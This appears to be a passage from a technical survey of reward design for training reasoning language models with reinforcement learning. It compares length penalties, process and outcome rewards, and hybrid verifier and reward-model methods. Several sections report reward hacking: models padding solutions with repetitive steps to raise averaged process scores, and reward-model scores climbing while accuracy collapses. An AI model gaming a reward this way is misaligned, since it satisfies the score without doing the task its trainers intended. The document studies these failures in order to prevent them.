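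ORPG also doesn't divide the length advantages by their standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct but one is too long, the long one gets a length advantage of −2.47 under GDPO and −0.88 under ORPG. A single long but correct solution therefore pushes the model towards brevity much less under ORPG.

### The shape of the penalty

Truncation is the simplest length penalty. Training cuts off a response at the length limit and gives it no reward, even if it was on the way to a correct answer. This is effectively a strict gate, since only correct responses that finish within the limit earn a reward.

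*DAPO* (2025) uses a softer version. Its penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily, reaching −1 at 20,480. It is meant mainly to avoid treating sound reasoning as wrong because it ran too long, and less to shorten responses. When the developers added this penalty to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, its AIME score rose from 38% to 41%. An earlier change, which excluded truncated responses from the update, had raised it from 30% to 36%.

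Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target length in the prompt. L1-Exact subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses the target, in either direction. L1-Max gives correct answers a reward that falls as they get longer, and gives wrong answers nothing:

$$r = \text{correct} \times \text{clip}\big(0.0003\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the response and "correct" is 1 or 0. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without a length target, mostly because of its AIME results, and L1-Max matched that model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with the exact target for about 300 steps and then with the maximum for about 100.

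After their truncation experiment, Liu and colleagues proposed LASER, which adds 0.5 to the reward of a correct answer within the target length. A longer correct answer keeps its ordinary reward. The next table compares these rules for a limit or target of 4,000 tokens, with DAPO's penalty rescaled to run from 4,000 to 8,000.

| Rule | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Correct, 6,000 | Wrong, 3,000 | Wrong, 6,000 |
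|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit (GDPO, ungated) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncation (DLER) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft overlong penalty (DAPO) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| L1-Exact | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| L1-Max | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LASER | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A fixed length limit is too loose for easy problems or too tight for hard ones. LASER-D, an extension of LASER, sorts problems into three levels by how many of the model's attempts are correct, and regularly resets the target length for each level. Each target is the shortest length expected to fit at least one correct attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the target for easy problems needs to fit only one response in six, while the target for hard problems must fit every response.

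Other methods adjust the strength of the penalty instead of the target. ALP, which Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that are correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also scales its penalty by this share, and compares lengths only among correct responses.

Several of these rules have been used to train DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on the same maths problems, with the following results on AIME.

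| Rule | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 4,096, standard GRPO | 28.9% → 19.2% | 15,956 → 2,481 |
| L1-Max, target 4,096 | 28.9% → 20.0% | 15,956 → 1,718 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 28.9% → 31.0% | 15,956 → 5,915 |
| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 28.9% → 34.2% | 15,956 → 5,750 |
| Truncation at 4,000, DLER | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |

The two truncation rows differ by 15 points despite using nearly the same penalty, although the first four rows suggest that the penalty's shape matters a great deal. In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the optimisation. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems gave no signal because all 16 attempts scored zero, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. DLER skips problems whose attempts all score the same and normalises advantages over the whole batch. It also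 raises the upper clipping limit, which had mostly held back rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. Response length fell, then grew again towards the length limit as the model took on harder problems.

When Liu and colleagues applied this recipe to several penalties on DeepSeek-R1-7B, each penalty gave a different trade-off between response length and accuracy on the same Pareto front. This fits the gating result, in which GDPO already used much of the DLER recipe and gating increased both accuracy and response length. The choice of penalty still matters, because the collapses in Lee and colleagues' experiments came from rewards that kept applying length pressure to wrong answers.

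DLER's advantage also shrinks on stronger models. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy barely changed, from 55.4% to 55.6%. A version that halved the length limit on problems the model usually solved shortened responses by about another 10%, but AIME accuracy fell to 53.9%. On an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% even with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to training on problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by applying only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, at 70% strength. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME, and its responses were 46% shorter than the original's across the five benchmarks.

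All these rules score the length of the whole response. As *APR* (2026) points out, they don't distinguish redundant checks from necessary steps, so a model may learn to leave out either.

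## Process rewards and outcome rewards

A process reward scores each step of a solution, so it can identify where the solution went wrong. If a ten-step solution fails because of its seventh step, an outcome reward discourages all ten steps equally, while a process reward can target the seventh. The two rewards can conflict, because plausible steps sometimes lead to a wrong answer and flawed steps sometimes lead to a right one.

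*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference. Both formulas give 4π, so the answer is correct. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the opposite case. A model asked to maximise $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers assumed that all four were equal and worked tidily from there to 3/4. The true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.81, but the solution still got a process score of 0.736.

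Such cases don't by themselves make the two rewards conflict. Suppose a share $c$ of the responses to a problem is correct, and the average process score is $s_+$ among correct responses and $s_-$ among wrong ones. The covariance of the two rewards has the same form as the one for correctness and brevity:

$$c(1-c)(s_+ - s_-)$$

The rewards therefore reinforce each other, at least at first, if correct solutions get higher step scores on average.

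Outcome rewards can improve reasoning for a similar reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO with outcome rewards makes correct reasoning more likely. The proof assumes, among other things, that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Beyond Correctness*. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer, a share $v$ of responses is sound, and flawed reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The average outcome reward is then $v + \varepsilon(1-v)$. Ye and colleagues argue that the second term lets a model raise its reward without reasoning any better. This can happen only if $\varepsilon$ rises. The danger is greatest for weak models, because a rise in $\varepsilon$ adds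 more to the reward when $v$ is low. If $v$ is 20% and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, raising $v$ by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the reward, and raising $\varepsilon$ by one point adds 0.8.

### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

Estimates of how often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning range from almost never to more than half the time. Ye and colleagues had Claude check about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested several models on MATH-500 and called the rate of disagreement between answer and reasoning "extremely low". They argue that a maths problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one.

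Difficulty explains part of the gap. Human annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024) checked solutions with correct final answers and found errors in 3.5% of those for the school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% for the MATH competition set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites even higher error rates from a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% from o3-mini came with fully correct reasoning. Those models are now old, and a final answer to such a problem can be much easier to guess than to prove.

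The share of correct answers counted as flawed depends just as much on how a flaw is defined. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in explorations that the model abandoned or mistakes that it repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. Only the other two solutions, 1.3% of the 154, lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them had to count how many values lay below 14 and wrongly treated two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

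A process reward that penalizes every false step would therefore penalize many solutions that should be rewarded. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) addresses this with a scorer that tracks whether each step breaks the reasoning or repairs it. It reports better results in reinforcement learning with this scorer than with several standard process reward models.

Judges also miss many flaws, and giving them the right answer doesn't seem to help when the solution's final answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions. The judges flagged an average of 52% of the flawed solutions with correct answers when they had no reference answer and 44% when they had one, a difference that could be due to chance. On solutions with wrong answers, the reference answer raised detection by 30 percentage points, since the judges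 could see that the two answers differed. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, detection was 66 points lower than with the true reference answer.

The judge in the MATH-500 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have overlooked some flaws because it had reference solutions to compare with, although full solutions offer more help than a bare answer. The models tested may also have been stronger than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ye and colleagues measured their 26% before that model had any reinforcement learning. After the Qwen model was trained with outcome rewards alone, Claude found flaws in 8% of the model's correct responses to test problems. The two checks may have used different problems, but the drop suggests that outcome rewards improved the reasoning.

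When there are few possible answers, process and outcome rewards often disagree, even for strong models. Wang and colleagues asked models to decide which of two responses was better, which a random guess would get right half the time, and to explain why. Among correct verdicts, the explanation was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

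Two other figures measure something different. In *PRIME*, experts found lucky guesses in 16.98% of responses to science and engineering problems. This is a share of all responses, and the experts seem to have labelled only those that were hard for an automatic verifier to judge. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from supplied documents, reports the reverse rate, finding that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

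### Step rewards that cannot change the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method gives every state a number called its potential. For a language model, a state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ steps, and a natural potential $\Phi(s_t)$ is the estimated chance of finishing correctly from there. With no discounting of later rewards, each step earns the change in potential:

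$$F_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Step rewards that are not based on a potential can encourage pointless behaviour. For example, a driver who is rewarded for approaching a destination, and not penalised for moving away, can collect rewards forever by circling. A potential prevents this because moving away subtracts exactly the reward that approaching added. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added step reward not based on a potential can change the best policy in some environments.

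Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_T = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The guarantee requires every finished response to have the same potential, usually zero. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and two of its rollouts go as follows.

| Rollout | Potentials | Step rewards | Sum |
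|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | +0.1, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.5 |

Adding these sums changes the outcome rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the advantages stay the same. If every token in a response gets the same advantage, potential-based rewards have no effect.

They can help only by assigning credit to individual steps. If a trainer credits each step with the outcome reward $r$ plus the step rewards from that point on, the total is

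$$r + F_t + F_{t+1} + \dots + F_T = r - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The three steps of the correct rollout get +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1, and the steps of the wrong one get −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2. The step that cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2 gets the largest penalty. Because $\Phi(s_{t-1})$ is fixed before the model writes step $t$, subtracting it doesn't change the average update, though it can reduce the noise.

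Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates. This result doesn't cover GRPO, which keeps no such estimates.

The guarantee is easy to lose in practice. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, normalises the step rewards before adding them up. Subtracting the average reward from every step can favour long solutions. If two rollouts have four and eight steps and the step rewards in each sum to −0.5, the average step reward is −1/12. After subtraction, the sums are −0.17 for the short rollout and +0.17 for the long one.

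*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning as the potential, but doesn't fix the potential's value at the end. The step rewards then add up to the score of the finished response, which differs between rollouts. The score therefore acts as an ordinary second reward and can conflict with correctness.

### Adding process scores to the outcome reward

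Most process rewards aren't differences of a potential, so adding them to the outcome reward changes what the model is trained for. Ye and colleagues tested the usual blend, which multiplies the average step score by 0.8 and adds it to the outcome reward. They compared it with outcome-only GRPO and with their own method, PROF, which uses process scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. PROF-POS applies process scores only to correct responses, while PROF-BOTH also applies them to wrong ones.

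| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending lowered accuracy for all three models. Their responses kept getting longer and lost nearly all their variety as the models learned to pad solutions with repetitive steps. Averaging the step scores rewards this padding. For example, a solution with three sound steps scoring 0.9 each and one flawed step scoring 0.1 has an average of 0.7. Adding four trivial but true steps that also score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8 without fixing the mistake.

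The loss was greatest on Llama, probably because the process reward model was trained on output from Qwen models and scored unfamiliar reasoning poorly. The reward model's size mattered less. When Ye and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, blending gave 47.5% on the larger Qwen model, about the same as before.

Process rewards can do much better when the step scores are exact. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list every calculation. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the reference, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also had the reasoning on 45 test questions checked for contradictions, invalid moves and unsupported jumps.

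| Process weight | Outcome weight | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward alone gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above the outcome reward alone. Partial credit is especially useful for a weak model, because all five of its attempts at a problem may fail. This process reward also partly measures the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer.

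Yet the process reward alone also led to the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write that it produced more valid steps, but their measurements show the opposite. The model wrote long solutions that included the expected calculations but repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Giving the outcome reward a 10% weight raised the number of valid solutions from 10 to 27 out of 45, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

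The score at a process weight of 0.1 is oddly low, below the scores at both 0 and 0.5. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals. The 4.5-point gap between the scores at 0.1 and 0 is too large to come only from the choice of test questions, but it may reflect ordinary variation between training runs, since there is only one result for each mixture.

### Filtering by agreement

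PROF uses step scores to select rollouts for training, not as direct rewards. It generates more rollouts than it needs, for example 16 for an update that uses eight, and separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. It keeps as even a mix of the two as it can. Among the correct rollouts, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, leaving out any that have only one step or too many. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with low step scores. It then computes ordinary outcome-based advantages for the rollouts it kept.

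Padding can still improve a correct solution's chance of being selected, but it can't raise the solution's reward above that of other correct answers. This probably explains why PROF worked where blending failed. With the smaller process reward model, the two versions of PROF still scored 51.0% and 50.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The filter is fairly weak. When Ye and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct responses, they removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that random selection would remove. By their figures, about 18% of the kept responses would be flawed, down from 26% before filtering, and nearly two-thirds of the dropped responses were sound.

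The choice of responses still mattered. Selecting at random from both the correct and the wrong responses did only slightly better than plain GRPO. Ranking the two groups together did worst, because wrong responses often contain several correct steps and so get high average process rewards. Most of the benefit came from choosing among the correct responses.

PROF also reduced flawed reasoning in correct test responses from 8% to 6%, again as judged by Claude. In another check, Ye and colleagues took problems that both models had solved, cut each solution off after every step and completed each partial solution eight times. PROF's partial solutions led to the right answer more often on all five benchmarks. Its steps may have been sounder or more explicit, but this check measures how useful the steps are for reaching the answer, not whether they are true.

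Generating and scoring the extra rollouts takes more computation, so Ye and colleagues also compared PROF with a version of GRPO that trained on all 16 rollouts. PROF still improved more for the same estimated amount of computation.

### Centring the scores of wrong answers

PROGRS, a method by Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, keeps process scores in the reward but adjusts them for wrong responses. It subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses in a group from each wrong response's score, and leaves the scores of correct responses unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting scores by a weight and adds them to the usual outcome advantage.

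In the maximisation problem, the wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong responses in its group averaged 0.643. Centring subtracts that average, which leaves a process score of 0.093. The solution still ranks above most of the other wrong answers, but it no longer gets a large bonus for being fluent.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues claim that centring leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces its noise. That isn't correct. Let $W$ be the probability that the policy answers the prompt wrongly. Subtracting a constant $b$ from the score of every wrong rollout removes $b$ times the following term from the expected gradient, for a group of $G$ rollouts:

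$$E\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\Big] = G \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = G\,\nabla W$$

The last step uses the fact that $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$. The sum would be zero if it covered all responses, because their probabilities always add up to 1. The probability of a wrong answer can change, so its gradient is not generally zero. (The average score varies from group to group, which this calculation ignores, but that doesn't make the term vanish.)

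Without centring, then, the process scores of wrong responses push the model towards being wrong, and the push grows with the average of those scores. Centring removes this push. If the correct responses in the same group average 0.8, their average lead over the wrong responses is only 0.157 before centring and 0.8 after it, so much of the process score now acts as an additional reward for correctness.

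The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over ten runs. The baseline is outcome-only training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. PROGRS also includes a coherence penalty, which lowers the process score when the scores of neighbouring steps differ sharply.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% |
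| DAPO, outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS without coherence penalty | 8 | 71.8% | 50.5% | 33.5% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% | 50.3% | 35.7% |
| One average subtracted from all responses | 4 | 63.8% | 50.8% | 30.4% |

Removing the centring lowered the MATH-500 score by 7.1 points and left the model slightly below the outcome-only baseline with the same number of rollouts. The version in the last row subtracts the same average from right and wrong answers, which leaves the expected gradient roughly unchanged. It scored 10 points below PROGRS on MATH-500, so treating wrong answers separately evidently does more than reduce noise.

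PROGRS's lead over DAPO likely comes from ranking responses with the same outcome. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, outcome rewards give no signal, while PROGRS can still favour the most promising attempt. Extra weight on correctness can't explain the lead, because DAPO trains only on correctness.

The advantage was less consistent on a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS with eight rollouts scored 81.5% on MATH-500, above the stronger DAPO baseline's 77.3%, but it scored only 57.0% on AMC, below DAPO's 66.0%. The comparisons also leave out the compute needed to run the process reward model.

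Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also tried filtering out rollouts with low coherence, which gave only 63.0% on MATH-500. This doesn't contradict PROF's results, because each prompt had just four rollouts before filtering and the filter used a different criterion. PROGRS scored higher than PROF on four benchmarks and lower on MinervaMath (22.4% against 30.0%), but the two papers' training setups differed in too many ways to rank the methods.

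### Rewarding sound reasoning only when the answer is right

Gating is another way to stop process rewards from favouring wrong answers. In *PRIME*, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and a verifier judged the reasoning sound. As with the gated length reward, the covariance of this reward with correctness can't be negative.

Two Qwen3 base models were trained for 300 steps, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the verifier. In the baseline, the same verifier checked only the answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 37.12% to 41.70% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model improved on every benchmark, including from 21.0% to 29.6% on AIME 2024. The larger model improved on six but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions.

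These gains are surprisingly large, since the verifier recognised only 45.92% of the lucky guesses in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. That was the best result among the eight verifiers they tested on these cases, and four specialised verifiers caught between 5% and 12%. Wang and colleagues deliberately included responses that are hard to judge, so the verifier may have caught a larger share of ordinary lucky guesses during training.

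The quality of the verifier mattered considerably. When Qwen3-8B checked both answer and reasoning, the smaller model reached 37.16%, no better than when GPT-OSS-120B checked the answer alone. Across five verifiers, the verifier's accuracy on the benchmark explained more than 90% of the variation in the trained models' scores, although five data points are few for such a claim.

A gate can also leave the ordinary reward for correct answers intact and add a bonus for sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues used this design to train judges that compare two responses. A wrong verdict earned 0, and a correct one earned 1, plus a bonus if its explanation resembled a human critique. They used human critiques because models were poor at assessing explanations unaided. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed explanations correctly 73% of the time on its own and 92% when it compared their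 main points with those of a human critic.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.) When the bonus was also given for wrong verdicts, accuracy was 62.8%, and the judge's critiques stopped becoming more like human ones late in training. Limiting the bonus to correct verdicts therefore accounts for only about 0.6 points of accuracy, and most of the gain came from the bonus itself.

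The weight a process reward needs may depend on the task. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of a process reward in an outcome-gated reward for logic problems. With no process reward, training made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. A process weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse this decline.

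## Learned reward models and confidence scores beside a verifier

A learned reward model gives each response a graded score, so it can rank the responses to a problem even when all of them pass the verifier or all fail. Step-level scorers can do this too, but most of the reward models below rate the whole response.

A reward model can also give credit to correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared checkers on 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard to check, for example because an answer has several valid forms. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 1, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 7, it did worse than the checker on both counts, accepting 62.4%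 of the correct answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's mistakes matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added errors to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to program. With error rates up to 20%, the model's score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such studies often use random errors, while real verifiers usually follow fixed rules. A checker that always rejects 0.25 when the reference answer is 1/4 trains the model to avoid decimals, which random errors would not do.

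### Wrong answers with high scores

Adding a reward model's score to a verifier's reward can rank a wrong answer highest. Suppose the reward model gives a terse correct answer 2, another correct answer 5, a fluent wrong answer 7 and another wrong answer 1. If the verifier adds 1 for each correct answer, the totals are 3, 6, 7 and 1. The fluent wrong answer gets the largest advantage, and training discourages the terse correct one because its total is below the average of 4.25.

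Such misrankings are fairly common. In groups with both accepted and rejected responses, Tao and colleagues' reward model scored the accepted response higher in 79% of comparisons on average. In about one group in seven, it did little better than chance.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an early and influential recipe for training open models with verifiers, advised against adding reward-model scores to the verifier's reward. Its developers trained a model on school maths problems at six strengths of the KL penalty, with and without the scores. The verifier alone gave better maths results, and adding the scores made results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. The reward model seems to have learned general preferences, so it may have helped little with arithmetic. The developers still used the reward model as the starting point for the network that estimates how well a response is likely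 to do.

### How HERO keeps the verifier's decision

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses the reward model only to separate responses that have the same verifier result. It first divides the responses to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. Within each set, it rescales the model scores $s$ so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

It then places the two sets in separate ranges:

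$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if accepted} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, accepted responses receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. These rewards give the four responses above the following advantages.

| Response | Model score | Plain sum | Each reward normalised, then added | HERO |
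|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | 2 | −0.45 | +0.23 | +0.78 |
| Correct, well explained | 5 | +0.64 | +1.32 | +0.95 |
| Wrong, fluent | 7 | +1.00 | +0.31 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, confused | 1 | −1.18 | −1.86 | −0.95 |

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, still puts the fluent wrong answer above the terse correct one. HERO does not.

The narrow ranges limit the reward model only when a group contains both accepted and rejected responses. If the verifier rejects all four, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the narrowing, and the advantages are −0.64, +0.45, +1.18 and −1.00, the same as with the reward model alone. HERO can therefore credit a wrongly rejected answer in such a group. If the verifier accepts even one response, a wrongly rejected answer can get a reward of at most 0.05.

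Training with only a reward model is risky. When Tao and colleagues did this on hard-to-check problems, the average reward model score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to close to zero by step 150. With easy-to-check problems, accuracy didn't collapse.

HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the model scores vary widely. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for one problem and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, the weight is

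$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

With limits of 0.5 and 2 and $k = 5$, a problem with average variation has a weight of 1.25. The paper multiplies the rewards by this weight, but standard GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The weight can therefore have an effect only if the training code applies it to the advantages or leaves out that division.

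### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or an equal mixture. They tested each model on four easy-to-check benchmarks and two hard-to-check ones, for which GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
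|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every row, but its lead was largest after training on easy-to-check problems. The verifier should rarely reject a correct answer on those problems, so most of that gain must come from ranking responses with the same verifier result, not from correcting the verifier. Grading the rejected responses seems to matter most. When Tao and colleagues graded only those and gave every accepted response the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones.

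Plain mixing with equal weights did only slightly better than the verifier alone, scoring 58.7% versus 58.3% on the easy-to-check tests and 61.4% versus 61.0% on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks. HERO scored 62.0% and 73.2%. Putting 90% of the weight on the verifier lowered plain mixing's easy-to-check score to 55.9%.

Removing HERO's problem weights lowered its HardVerify-Math score from 73.2% to 69.4%. The test has 250 problems with one response to each, so the difference is nine or ten answers and could be chance. With a reward model ten times as large, HERO scored 62.8% on the easy-to-check tests and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math, which is no clear improvement. On a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, HERO again had the highest averages, but after training on easy-to-check problems, the model scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO than with the verifier alone (28.4%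 against 31.6%).

### Ranking instead of rescaling

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the scores, not their size. It ranks responses first by the verifier's result and then by a process reward model's score, and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. The four responses in the example get +0.67, +2, −0.67 and −2.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks, with one training run per method.

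| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 37.4% |
| Weighted sum, 20% verifier | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, 50% verifier | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, 80% verifier | 39.5% |
| GDPO | 37.6% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the verifier's strict priority. Strict priority can't be the whole explanation. Their process scores lie between 0 and 1, so a sum with 80% of the weight on the verifier also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The even spacing may account for the remaining 2.6 points, or some of them may be due to chance.

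Even spacing gives the reward model more influence than HERO does. If six of eight responses are correct, G3PO gives the lowest-ranked correct one an advantage of −0.86, while HERO keeps all six positive. G3PO didn't stop the model from exploiting the process scores. When training ran three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and responses grew from 395 to 740 tokens, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. Summing the two rewards did worse, with the process score rising from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy falling from 76.4% to 74.8%.

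A drawback of strict priority is that no process score can raise a wrongly rejected answer above an accepted one. A weighted sum could partly make up for the verifier's error.

Other recent methods give the reward model a smaller role. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) puts correct answers first, sorts them into bands by length, and uses the reward model's order only within a band. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge ranks only the responses that passed the verifier. If it ranks one of four responses first, ties two in the middle and ranks one last, their bonuses are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. When all the responses pass, only these bonuses distinguish them, so the update depends only on the judge's ranking. When fewer than two pass, there is no bonus. The judge therefore never grades failed attempts, although such grading seemed to help HERO most.

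### Rubrics

Much of the work in 2026 replaces the single model score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether each criterion holds, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The reward is the weight of the good features present plus the weight of the bad features avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for advising urgent care and 2 for not recommending a harmful drug. A response that gives the right diagnosis and doesn't recommend the drug, but fails to advise urgent care, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

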